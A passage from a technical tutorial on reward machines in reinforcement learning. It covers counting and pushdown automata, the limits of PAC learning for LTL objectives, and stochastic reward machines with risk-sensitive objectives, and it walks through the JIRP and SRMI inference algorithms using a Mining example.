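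The exact match was inevitable because replacing each guard with a label that appears whenever the guard is true turns QSRM into QRM. The experiment therefore confirms that guards can replace a labelling function, but it does not show that they speed up learning.

In continuous versions of the environment, neural-network versions of both algorithms scored well but did not reach the optimum. They beat a standard deep Q-network given the last 100 states as input. Those states should have covered the whole task, so the network had the information but did not learn to use it well.

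Guards also have a drawback, because the designer has to write coordinates into the machine. If the office moves, the guards have to change, whereas a machine that takes "office reached" as input can stay the same. Simple guards also work better when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers. It would be very hard to write "there is a cup on the table" as inequalities over the pixels of a camera image. The machine still has a finite number of states, so it can't express the parcel task unless the raw state contains the count.

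### Counters, variables and stacks

A machine needs unbounded memory to count without a limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a finite machine. Each transition can test whether a counter is zero and can add or subtract a fixed number. The machine can also make silent transitions, which read no label.

A machine with two states and one counter can express the parcel task for any number of parcels. A pickup adds 1 to the counter. A visit to the door with a non-zero counter subtracts 1 and moves the machine to a helper state. A silent transition then returns it to the first state, with a reward of 1 if the counter is now zero and 0 otherwise. With two or more counters, a machine can simulate any computer program.

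The counter shortens the specification, but the learner's table stays about as large as with a capped reward machine, because it has a separate entry for every combination of environment state, machine state and counter value. In an episode of up to 100 steps, one such counter can take 101 values, and a pair can take $101^2 = 10{,}201$ combinations of values.

Bester and colleagues tested their automata in LetterEnv, a grid with letters on some squares. The agent has to visit A until it turns into B, which happens after $N$ visits, then visit B and C once each, and then visit D exactly $N$ times. Over 40 trials, a counting automaton needed far fewer steps than reward machines did. However, the comparison used a separate reward machine and policy for every value of $N$, although a single capped machine could have covered them all. Part of the gain therefore came from training one policy and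 not many. (In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote the formal task description from which the authors built the automaton.)

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) goes further and allows variables. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) comes from software verification, where monitors check the events of a running program against a specification. After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be satisfied, much as in the LTL translation above, but the remainder can contain stored values, such as the number in "visit D seven more times". The agent sees the current remainder alongside the environment state.

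Their main experiment changed LetterEnv so that A shows a number $N$ between 1 and 10. The agent has to read it, visit B and C, and then visit D $N$ times. With 20 runs for each value of $N$, agents with RML learned the task for all ten values. Agents with counting automata failed whenever $N$ was above 3, because the authors had built the automata to recognise only the events "A shows 1", "A shows 2" and "A shows 3". The cut-off was arbitrary, and an automaton with seven more transitions would have handled the other values. The experiment therefore shows only that RML saves the designer from listing every value in advance. For $N$ up to 3, agents using counting automata with QRM-style updates learned faster than agents using RML, which has no such updates yet.

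A second experiment measures how much memory helps, which the original QRM experiments did not settle. Donnelly and colleagues fixed $N$ at 1 and trained for 1,000 episodes. Agents that saw the remainder learned to succeed consistently, even without extra rewards for intermediate progress. An agent that received rewards from an RML monitor but did not see the remainder never learned to succeed consistently.

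The RML paper also argues that RML specifications stay small where counting automata grow. In its example, the agent must visit C next if it has seen A fewer than $M$ times, and D otherwise. The paper concludes that a counting automaton needs $M$ branches because it can test only for zero. However, a single zero-test is enough if the first A sets the counter to $M-1$ and each later A subtracts 1 until it reaches zero. The clearer advantage of RML is that events can carry values. The drawback is that the number of possible remainders may be infinite, in which case tabular Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee.

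A pushdown reward machine has a stack, a list where it can add and remove symbols only at the top. Varricchione and colleagues use one for a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then return by the same path. The machine adds each outward move to the stack. At each step back, the agent must reverse the move on top of the stack, and the machine then removes that move.

With four directions, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks of up to ten symbols, and a policy that takes the full stack as input needs entries for each of them. But the right move depends only on the top symbol, and a policy that takes only that symbol as input has five cases, including the empty stack. In a 5 by 5 maze, agents learned the task with either kind of policy. In the 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 mazes, only the agent with the top-symbol policy succeeded. A counting automaton, which has to store the whole path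 as one large number, worked only in the smallest maze, and it failed there too when QRM-style updates were added.

Hiding most of the stack can also remove information the agent needs. In another test, the stack held between one and five paint stains, and the agent had to order the right amount of soap. Only the agent that saw all five symbols ordered optimally. Varricchione and colleagues give a way to check whether the top $k$ symbols are enough, but it requires first solving the task with the full stack, which is the computation that hiding symbols is meant to avoid.

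### Objectives over infinite runs

LTL originally described systems that never stop. Over an infinite run, $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ holds if the run reaches the goal at any time, however late, and $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ holds only if the run is safe at every step. A policy's value is then the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for such objectives would ensure that, after $N$ samples, the learner outputs a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows this in all environments if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines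 whether the formula is true. "$a$ holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ do not.

Their example has a starting state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Always choosing the first action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, however small $p$ is, and always choosing the second never does.

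Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, its data are the same whichever action is the good one, so it can only guess. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ tries is $(1-p)^N$, and a guess fails at least half the time in one of the two possible worlds. The failure probability there is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, so a guarantee requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 161 samples if $p = 0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no $N$ chosen in advance works for every environment. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on this example with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed steeply more samples as $p$ fell.

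Safety has the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), a concurrent paper, proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all "always stay safe" objectives. For example, an agent might have to choose between a perfectly safe room and one with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step. The second room is 99.9% safe over 1,000 steps, but an accident is certain over an infinite run, so staying there forever has value 0, while staying in the first room has value 1. A tiny error in an estimated probability can therefore make the best policy look like the worst.

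Discounting avoids this difficulty by giving late events little weight. In the example with two actions, suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$. The right action is worth only about 0.01, so a wrong guess loses almost no value. But discounting also changes the agent's objective. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, while a slow route has a 1% chance of arriving at each step and is certain to arrive eventually. The slow route's discounted value is only 0.09, against 0.9 for the fast route. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 makes the slow route better (0.91), but if its chance per step is 0.1%, the fast route is again worth more.

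Alur and colleagues proved that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward machine gives the right optimal policy under all transition probabilities. Long-run average reward works for "eventually" and "always", but it fails for "infinitely often", at least with machines that read only labels, because an event can recur forever but so rarely that it barely changes the average.

A designer who knows more about the environment can still get a guarantee. For example, a known lower bound on the transition probabilities rules out arbitrarily small values of $p$. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee for the infinite-run objectives themselves. The theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that the number of samples its algorithm needs must depend on more than $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the environment.

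The other option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers objectives whose value one can compute to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. The discounted return from a reward machine qualifies because, if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the rewards after the first $k$ steps change the return by at most $\gamma^k r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. A designer who compiles "eventually reach the goal" into a discounted reward machine can therefore have a PAC guarantee for the discounted reward, but not for the probability of ever reaching the goal.

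## Stochastic reward machines, which output random rewards

The reward machine for Mining outputs a reward of exactly 1.1 for every load of platinum, although prices change from day to day. Three parts of such a task can be random, and each has its own extension of reward machines.

First, the reward can be random. An agent that delivers platinum may get anything from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the market.

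Second, the reward machine's change of state can be random. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) gives the example of a coffee machine that malfunctions 10% of the time and makes bad coffee, which earns a reward of 0.1 at the office instead of 1. Picking up coffee can therefore lead to either of two reward machine states. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues introduced probabilistic reward machines for tasks like this in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (2021).

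Third, event detection can be unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that has to dig up gold but cannot reliably tell it from fool's gold. The robot has only a probability that each square contains gold, so after digging it cannot be sure which state its reward machine is in. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over machine states.

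(The agent's slips in Mining are random too, but they belong to the environment's transition probabilities, which Q-learning already handles.)

Stochastic reward machines cover only random rewards. Their state changes are deterministic, and they assume that the labels are correct.

### The definition and a walk through Mining

Corazza and colleagues define a stochastic reward machine as a tuple $(V, v_I, 2^{\mathcal{P}}, O, \delta, \sigma)$. The states, the labels and the transition function $\delta$ are the same as in a deterministic machine. The new element is $O$, a finite set of probability distributions over rewards, and the output function now picks from it:

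$$\sigma : V \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to O$$

Formally, each member of $O$ is a cumulative distribution function, which gives, for every number $x$, the probability that the reward is at most $x$. The focus is on distributions over a bounded interval $[a,b]$, and $U([a,b])$ denotes the uniform one.

A designer can make the Mining machine stochastic by changing two outputs. In state $v_2$ (equipment and platinum), the label {M} gives $U([0.9, 1.3])$ instead of 1.1. In $v_3$ (equipment and gold), it gives $U([0.8, 1.2])$ instead of 1. Every other transition outputs $U([0,0])$, which is always 0.

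As the agent moves, the machine reads the labels and produces a sequence of distributions. The environment then draws one reward from each. Here is the successful walk from earlier, with two possible sets of draws:

| Label | Next machine state | Output | Rewards, first episode | Rewards, second episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | $v_I$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
| {E} | $v_1$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
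| ∅ | $v_1$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
| {P} | $v_2$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
| ∅ | $v_2$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
| ∅ | $v_2$ | $U([0,0])$ | 0 | 0 |
| {M} | $v_T$ | $U([0.9,1.3])$ | 0.95 | 1 |

No deterministic machine can produce both episodes, because their labels are identical but their last rewards differ. Deterministic reward machines are a special case of stochastic ones, since setting $a = b$ in every output puts all the probability on a single number.

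The random prices add no machine states, so the agent's table stays the same size. However, they make individual payments less informative. The two price ranges overlap between 0.9 and 1.2, and three quarters of the payments for each ore fall in that range. Platinum is worth more on average, but a gold sale brings in more than a platinum sale about 28% of the time. The machine state still records which ore the agent is carrying, because it depends on the labels, not the payment.

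For the same reason, these machines cannot store a price from one payment to the next. Suppose the agent could make two deliveries in one episode and the market kept its price all day. A high first payment would then predict a high second one, and the agent could use it to decide whether to make another trip. In a stochastic reward machine, the second payment is drawn independently of the first, from a distribution that the labels determine. To model a lasting price, the designer would have to put it into the labels or the environment state.

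### Why QRM still converges

QRM updates the table of every machine state after each step, using the machine to look up rewards that the agent did not receive. For stochastic machines, Corazza and colleagues replace the looked-up reward with a sample from $\sigma(v,\ell)$ and leave the rest of the update unchanged. For example, each time the agent reaches the market, QRM draws a platinum price for the $v_2$ table and a gold price for the $v_3$ table, regardless of what the agent is carrying.

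The convergence proof for Q-learning already allows for this. In the model that Watkins and Dayan used for their 1992 proof, the reward is random and only its mean has to depend on the current state and action alone. In the product process, that mean is

$$\bar r\big((s,v),a\big) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(v, L(s,a,s'))\big]$$

The right-hand side depends on $s$, $v$ and $a$, so the condition holds. Each sample equals its mean plus a zero-mean error. Because the rewards are bounded, a suitably shrinking learning rate averages out these errors.

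The move onto the market square with platinum shows the effect of the learning rate. The episode ends there, so the target is the sampled price. If the $n$th update of this entry uses $\alpha = 1/n$, the entry is the average of the prices drawn so far. One price has a standard deviation of about 0.115, and the average of 100 prices has one of about 0.012, which is small compared with the gap of 0.1 between the two ores' mean prices. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in the original OfficeWorld experiment, the entry would equal the latest price, and the table would rank gold above platinum 28% of the time, however long the agent trained.

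An agent that knows the machine doesn't need to sample rewards. It can use the mean of $\sigma(v,\ell)$ in the update, which converges to the same limit without the noise from prices.

### Equivalence in expectation

For deterministic machines, the natural notion of equivalence is that both output the same rewards on every label sequence. Corazza and colleagues relax this for stochastic machines. Let $A(\lambda)_i$ be the $i$th distribution that machine $A$ outputs on the label sequence $\lambda$. Two machines $A$ and $B$ are equivalent in expectation if

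$$\mathbb{E}[A(\lambda)_i] = \mathbb{E}[B(\lambda)_i]$$

for every label sequence $\lambda$ and every step $i$. The Mining machine stays equivalent in expectation if platinum pays exactly 1.1 every time, or if it pays 0 or 2.2 on the toss of a coin. The two machines may also have different numbers of states.

According to Lemma 1 of Corazza and colleagues, two machines related in this way always lead to the same optimal policy in a given environment. The proof, in the longer version of the paper, starts with two machines that have the same states and transitions and differ only in their outputs. Q-functions depend on rewards only through their means, so both machines give every policy the same Q-function, and the same policies are optimal.

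For machines with different states, replacing every output of $A$ with its mean gives a deterministic machine $\hat A$, and doing the same to $B$ gives $\hat B$. By the first step, $A$ has the same optimal policy as $\hat A$, and $B$ has the same optimal policy as $\hat B$. Because $A$ and $B$ have equal means, $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ output identical rewards on every label sequence, so they also share an optimal policy.

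A direct calculation gives a slightly stronger result. Write $m(\lambda)$ for the mean of the last reward after the label sequence $\lambda$, and $P_\pi(\lambda)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ produces that sequence. The expected return is then

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \sum_{|\lambda| = t} P_\pi(\lambda)\, m(\lambda)$$

Here a policy chooses actions from the history of environment states and labels, since the two machines may have different states. The probabilities $P_\pi(\lambda)$ depend on the environment and the policy but not on the rewards. Machines with the same $m$ therefore give every policy the same expected return, so they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that changing the rewards in an ordinary MDP does not change the order of the policies if the expected reward of each state and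 action stays the same.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, doubling every reward changes all the non-zero means but leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### A sure reward and a gamble with the same mean

Suppose Mining had two markets. One pays 1 for any ore, and the other pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both payments have mean 1, so QRM converges to the same value for a delivery at either market. If the market with random payments is one step closer, the agent always goes there, because the extra step to the other market multiplies the value of the fixed payment by $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent then receives 0 on about half its trips.

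Many people would choose differently. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher mean, 5.5, but a cautious person might well prefer the first.

One way to measure such caution is entropic risk, which converts an uncertain return $G$ into the certain amount that the agent would accept in its place:

$$\text{Entr}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big]$$

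A larger $\beta$ means stronger risk aversion. A certain reward of 1 is worth 1 for every $\beta$. An equal chance of a reward of 0 or 2 is worth 0.76 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.43 if $\beta = 1.5$.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, work out an example in which this changes the best plan. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and moves only up or right. Six targets lie on the diagonal, each two moves further than the last. All but one of them pay one of two equally likely amounts. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the targets have these values:

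| Target | Possible payments | Mean | Entropic, $\beta = 0.5$ | Entropic, $\beta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 16.00 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | **17.92** | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 8.19 | **4.65** | 3.74 |
| 4 | 20 for certain | 4.19 | 4.19 | **4.19** |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 6.04 | 4.00 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.88 |

A stochastic reward machine can express these rewards, with one label per target. Lemma 1 permits replacing each output with its mean. Target 2 then always gives a reward of 35, or 17.92 after discounting, and an agent that plans with this machine chooses target 2 whatever its $\beta$. But the actual target 2 gives no reward half the time. For an agent with $\beta = 0.5$, it is worth 1.39, less than a third of target 3's value.

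Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar error in an inventory problem. A warehouse holds up to two items, and the profit in each period depends on random demand. For a fixed ordering policy, they estimated the distribution of the discounted total profit and compared it with simulations. When they replaced each period's profit with its mean, given the current stock and the order, the estimated probability that the total would stay below a given level was off by up to 0.145. When they kept the individual profits, the largest error was 0.012. Averaging also reduced the estimated variance, so the business looked safer than it was. Ma and Yu point out that applying Q-learning directly has the same effect, because its values retain only the means.

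### What a risk-sensitive learner needs

Knowing the right distributions may still not be enough, because a risk-sensitive choice can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Suppose the agent receives two payments and must pay a bill of 2 at the end, with no discounting. The first payment is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

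If the first payment was 1, taking the sure 1 covers the bill, but if it was 0, only winning the gamble does. An agent that chooses accordingly covers the bill with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$. But $\delta$ depends on labels, not rewards, so unless the labels reveal the first payment, the machine is in the same state either way. An agent that sees only the environment state and the machine state must then use the same rule in both cases, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 whether it always takes the sure 1, always gambles, or mixes the two.

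*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) has a four-step example with the same two numbers. The example scores policies by conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Every policy that ignores the history scores 0.5, while one that uses it scores 0.75.

The usual remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state. Moghimi and colleagues keep a running total $C_t$, which they call the stock, and update it after each reward:

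$$C_{t+1} = \frac{C_t + R_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The final total is then $\gamma^t$ times the sum of the current stock and the return still to come, so the agent can evaluate its position at any step without knowing the history. With a reward machine, the state consists of the environment state, the machine state and the stock. Prices from a continuous range give infinitely many possible stocks, so a tabular learner has to round them.

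Skalse and Abate proved that a designer can't, in general, avoid this by writing the risk aversion into the rewards. If two Markovian reward functions with $\gamma \ge 0.5$ rank all possible trajectories by return in the same order, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Risk aversion requires a curved function of the return, such as its logarithm, and no Markovian reward produces one. A reward machine makes the reward Markovian in the product process, but that alone doesn't remove this limitation.

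The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, though, including those the environment rules out. Skalse and Abate mention tree-shaped environments, with no further rewards after the last branch, as an exception. Mining is a similar case because the agent receives only one payment, at the end, and the designer can apply a concave function such as the square root to it. The sure payment of 1 is then worth 1, while the gamble is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{0} + \tfrac12\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. QRM would choose the safe market even if it were three steps further away, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. This makes the agent cautious about the size of the payment but not about how long it takes to arrive. Skalse and Abate also warn that rewards tailored to one environment require detailed knowledge of it and may not produce the same behaviour in another.

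### Would a machine of means do?

A deterministic machine that outputs mean rewards, like the one used in the proof of Lemma 1, seems to be enough if the learner needs only the means. Corazza and colleagues accept that an agent could learn and use such a machine, but they give two reasons for modelling the randomness explicitly. A stochastic machine gives information about the distribution of rewards, which makes the problem easier to interpret. It also corresponds directly to the random reward function it models, which makes the exposition clearer.

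The objection holds for an agent that already has the machine and wants the highest expected return, because a machine that outputs the mean rewards leads to the same policy with less noisy updates.

The argument from interpretability works for a machine that somebody has written by hand with the correct distributions. A reader can see from $U([0.9,1.3])$ that the reward for platinum is never below 0.9. The argument is weaker for machines that the paper's algorithm infers from data, because the algorithm estimates the centre of each output but gives every output the same width, $2\epsilon_c$, where $\epsilon_c$ is a noise bound that the agent receives in advance. In Mining $\epsilon_c$ is 0.2, so even with perfect estimates the inferred machine would list the reward for finding equipment as uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. A reader would learn more from the raw rewards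 that the algorithm collects for each transition. The paper's experiments also measure only how well the agents perform, not whether people understand the machines.

Clarity is a fair but modest argument for stochastic reward machines. A reward of 0.95 contradicts a deterministic machine that outputs 1.1, while a stochastic machine allows for it. But a designer could get the same result by keeping the deterministic machine and accepting any reward within $\epsilon_c$ of its output.

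A better argument for stochastic machines is that some uses need more than the mean reward. If platinum ever fetched 1.5, a designer could tell from a machine with $U([0.9,1.3])$ that either the machine or the labels were wrong. The distribution also lets a designer change the agent's attitude to risk later. If a market is known to pay 0 or 2 with equal probability, the gamble is worth 0.71 under square roots or 0.76 under entropic risk with $\beta = 0.5$, and neither value can be calculated from the mean of 1 alone. Both uses require accurate distributions, and QRM by itself uses only their means.

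## Learning a stochastic reward machine from noisy rewards

QRM needs a reward machine before it can start. An agent without one in Mining observes only labels and rewards, and must infer from them which past events matter and the average reward for each delivery. Corazza and colleagues developed an algorithm for this problem called stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI). It extends JIRP, an earlier algorithm that works only when rewards are noise-free.

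### JIRP, the method for exact rewards

Xu, Gavran and colleagues introduced JIRP in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts with a guess at the reward machine, called the hypothesis, and runs QRM with it. QRM updates the Q-table for the hypothesis's current state with the real reward, and updates the other Q-tables with rewards from the hypothesis.

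After each episode, the agent runs the hypothesis on the episode's labels and compares the outputs with the rewards it received. If they differ at any step, the trace is a counterexample. The agent adds it to a set $X$ and replaces the hypothesis with the smallest machine that reproduces every trace in $X$.

JIRP finds that machine by translating the statement "some machine with $k$ states reproduces every trace in $X$" into a formula of propositional logic. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. JIRP starts with $k = 1$ and adds a state each time the solver proves that no such values exist. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

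JIRP infers the smallest machine that fits the sample because a larger one could memorise the sample, with a separate chain of states for each trace, and would predict nothing useful about new traces. The convergence proof also depends on this choice. The true machine reproduces every trace, so the hypothesis never has more states than the true one. Each new hypothesis reproduces the counterexamples that refuted the earlier ones, so no hypothesis recurs. With finitely many reward values, only finitely many machines up to that size exist, so the replacements eventually stop. If episodes are long enough, the last hypothesis will, with probability 1, agree with the true machine on every label sequence that can occur, and QRM then converges to an optimal policy.

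Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on three sets of noise-free tasks, with 10 runs each. In one, a car had to cross a residential area. At junctions it had to stop for exactly one time unit if it was on an ordinary road, and not at all if it was on a priority road. JIRP learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. Two baselines, a hierarchical method and Q-learning with one memory bit per label, still received almost no reward after two million steps. The memory bits record only whether a label has ever occurred, which does not reveal whether the car has already stopped at the current junction, so part of JIRP's lead came from having a more suitable kind of memory.

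In OfficeWorld, JIRP reached optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while the baselines were still at about 60% of the best reward after 200,000 steps. In a Minecraft-like world, JIRP reached optimal policies within 400,000 steps, while the baselines were still at about 50% after 600,000 steps.

All these runs used a faster heuristic in place of the SAT solver. The heuristic starts with a tree-shaped machine that reproduces the sample, then merges states as long as the result still fits. This takes polynomial time but does not always produce the smallest machine, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

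### How noise defeats exact matching

JIRP treats any difference between an observed reward and the machine's output as a mistake in the machine. When prices in Mining are random, two walks along the same route earn different rewards, and no deterministic machine can reproduce both. The solver finds no suitable machine of any size, so JIRP keeps trying larger ones until it runs out of time.

Now suppose that no label sequence repeats, because every route crosses a different number of blank fields. Some machine then reproduces all the traces, but it has only one output for {M} in each state. Continuous prices almost never repeat, so after $n$ deliveries the agent has seen $n$ different payments, and the machine needs at least $n$ states. After 30 deliveries, it has at least 30, while the true machine has five. The extra states track how many blank fields the agent crossed, which doesn't affect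 the price.

Rounding the prices does not help in general. If the agent rounds to the nearest half, platinum prices of 1.2 and 1.3 become 1 and 1.5, and the contradiction returns. Rounding to whole numbers turns every price in Mining into 1, which removes the contradiction but also the difference between gold and platinum.

Corazza and colleagues therefore use averaging as a baseline. When the agent meets a counterexample, it pauses QRM and replays the same trajectory until it has enough samples of each reward. It averages the samples, merges averages that are close enough to be estimates of the same mean, and passes the cleaned traces to JIRP's solver. The user must supply a bound on the noise and the smallest gap between two different means, which together determine the number of samples.

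Twenty replays reduce the standard deviation of a platinum price from 0.115 to about 0.026, which is usually enough to tell a mean of 1.1 from a mean of 1. However, the replays use up steps that the agent could have spent exploring, and it cannot always repeat a trajectory. In the OfficeWorld of Xu and colleagues, each move goes astray 10% of the time. At that rate, a route of seven moves goes as planned with probability $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, so 20 copies take about 42 attempts. For a route of 50 moves, they take about 3,900. In a live market, the agent may be unable to replay anything. (Learning by queries, which Velasquez and colleagues use for probabilistic reward machines, is another alternative.)

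### SRMI step by step

SRMI leaves the rewards as they are and relaxes the test. The noise bound $\epsilon_c$ is the largest distance between a reward and the centre of its distribution. In Mining it is 0.2, half the width of each price range. Corazza and colleagues assume that the user knows this number, for example from the stated tolerance of a sensor. A trace with labels $\lambda$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ is $\epsilon_c$-consistent with a hypothesis $H$ if, at every step $i$,

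$$\big|\, r_i - \mathbb{E}[H(\lambda)_i] \,\big| \le \epsilon_c$$

A hypothesis with a mean of 1.1 for platinum thus accepts any payment from 0.9 to 1.3, but not a payment of 0. After each episode of QRM, SRMI goes through these steps:

1. Add the trace to $A$, the set of all traces so far. If it is consistent with the hypothesis, start the next episode.
2. If it is not, add it to $X$, the set of counterexamples. Keep the states and transitions of the hypothesis and try to shift its mean outputs so that it fits all of $X$.
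3. If no shift works, search for the smallest machine of any structure that fits $X$.
4. Recompute the mean outputs from the rewards in $A$, reset the Q-tables and continue.

Corazza and colleagues call a counterexample Type 1 if a shift can repair the hypothesis and Type 2 if the hypothesis needs a new structure. In Mining, a Type 1 counterexample shows that the hypothesis gives the wrong reward for an ore, while a Type 2 counterexample shows that its states don't track something they need to, for instance whether the agent has equipment.

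The search in step 3 is a constraint problem. For a machine with $n$ states, SRMI uses three kinds of variable:

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{p,\ell,q}$ | true or false | on label $\ell$, the machine moves from state $p$ to state $q$ |
| $o_{v,\ell}$ | real number | the mean output in state $v$ on label $\ell$ |
| $x_{\lambda,v}$ | true or false | the machine is in state $v$ after the label sequence $\lambda$ |

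Four formulas connect them. Before the first label, written $\langle\rangle$, the machine is in its start state and no other:

$$x_{\langle\rangle,v_I} \wedge \bigwedge_{v \ne v_I} \neg x_{\langle\rangle,v}$$

For every state and label, there is exactly one next state:

$$\bigwedge_{p,\,\ell} \Big[ \bigvee_{q} d_{p,\ell,q} \;\wedge \bigwedge_{q \ne q'} \big(\neg d_{p,\ell,q} \vee \neg d_{p,\ell,q'}\big) \Big]$$

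The other two formulas apply to every step of every trace in $X$, where $\lambda$ is the label sequence before the step, $\ell$ is the label and $r$ is the reward. One makes the machine follow its own transitions, and the other makes its outputs fit the rewards:

$$(x_{\lambda,p} \wedge d_{p,\ell,q}) \to x_{\lambda\ell,q} \qquad\qquad x_{\lambda,v} \to |o_{v,\ell} - r| \le \epsilon_c$$

Like JIRP, SRMI starts with one state and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution. A pure SAT solver cannot handle the real numbers in the last formula, so SRMI uses Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic. With $\epsilon_c = 0$, the last formula requires an exact match and the problem becomes the one JIRP solves, so SRMI's search is at least as hard as JIRP's in the worst case. For five states and 32 labels, the transitions alone take $5 \times 32 \times 5 = 800$ variables.

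### A small example by hand

Consider a cut-down Mining world with only two events, E and M. Reaching the market ends the episode. It pays between 0.9 and 1.3 if the agent has fetched equipment and nothing if it has not, so $\epsilon_c = 0.2$. The first hypothesis has a single state and outputs 0 on every label. Here are four episodes:

| Episode | Labels | Rewards | Mean that the hypothesis gives for {M} | Outcome |
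|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {M} | 0 | 0 | consistent |
| 2 | {E}, {M} | 0, 0.95 | 0 | a shift repairs it |
| 3 | {M} | 0 | 0.95 | needs a second state |
| 4 | {E}, {M} | 0, 1.25 | 0.95 | a shift repairs it |

After episode 2, $X$ contains one trace, and a one-state machine fits it if the output for {M} is between 0.75 and 1.15. SRMI then recomputes this output from $A$. It skips episode 1 because a reward of 0 does not fit the shifted hypothesis, which leaves only the reward of 0.95. The agent now expects 0.95 from every visit to the market, with or without equipment.

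Episode 3 contradicts this, because a single state's output for {M} would have to be at most 0.2 to fit episode 3 and at least 0.75 to fit episode 2. SRMI therefore tries two states, $p$ (the start) and $q$. Episode 3 requires $|o_{p,M}| \le 0.2$. In episode 2, the machine must have left $p$ on {E}, since otherwise $o_{p,M}$ would have to be at least 0.75. So $d_{p,E,q}$ is true, and $o_{q,M}$ is between 0.75 and 1.15. The recomputed outputs for {M} are 0 in $p$ and 0.95 in $q$. No trace yet shows the agent finding equipment twice, so the solver may choose any transition for {E} in $q$.

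In episode 4, the reward of 1.25 differs from 0.95 by 0.3. The output for {M} in $q$ must be within 0.2 of both rewards, so it must lie between 1.05 and 1.15. Shifting the output is enough, and SRMI sets it to $(0.95 + 1.25)/2 = 1.1$, which happens to be the true mean.

### Midranges and skewed prices

The last calculation used the midrange, the point halfway between the smallest and largest rewards on a transition. With the average, the hypothesis could contradict traces it is supposed to fit. If platinum has sold for 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 1.29, the average is about 1.01, which is 0.28 below the highest price. The midrange is 1.1, which is within 0.19 of all four prices. The midrange is also more accurate for uniformly distributed prices, with a standard deviation of about 0.003 after 100 sales, compared with 0.012 for the average.

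The midrange misestimates the mean if prices are skewed. Suppose platinum sells for 0.9 on nine days out of ten and 1.3 on the tenth. Its mean is 0.94 but its midrange is 1.1, so the agent would prefer platinum to gold, even though gold has a higher mean of 1.

For asymmetric noise, Corazza and colleagues keep two machines with the same states and transitions. The agent tests new traces against one, which outputs midranges, and QRM learns from the other, which outputs averages.

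### What the noise can hide

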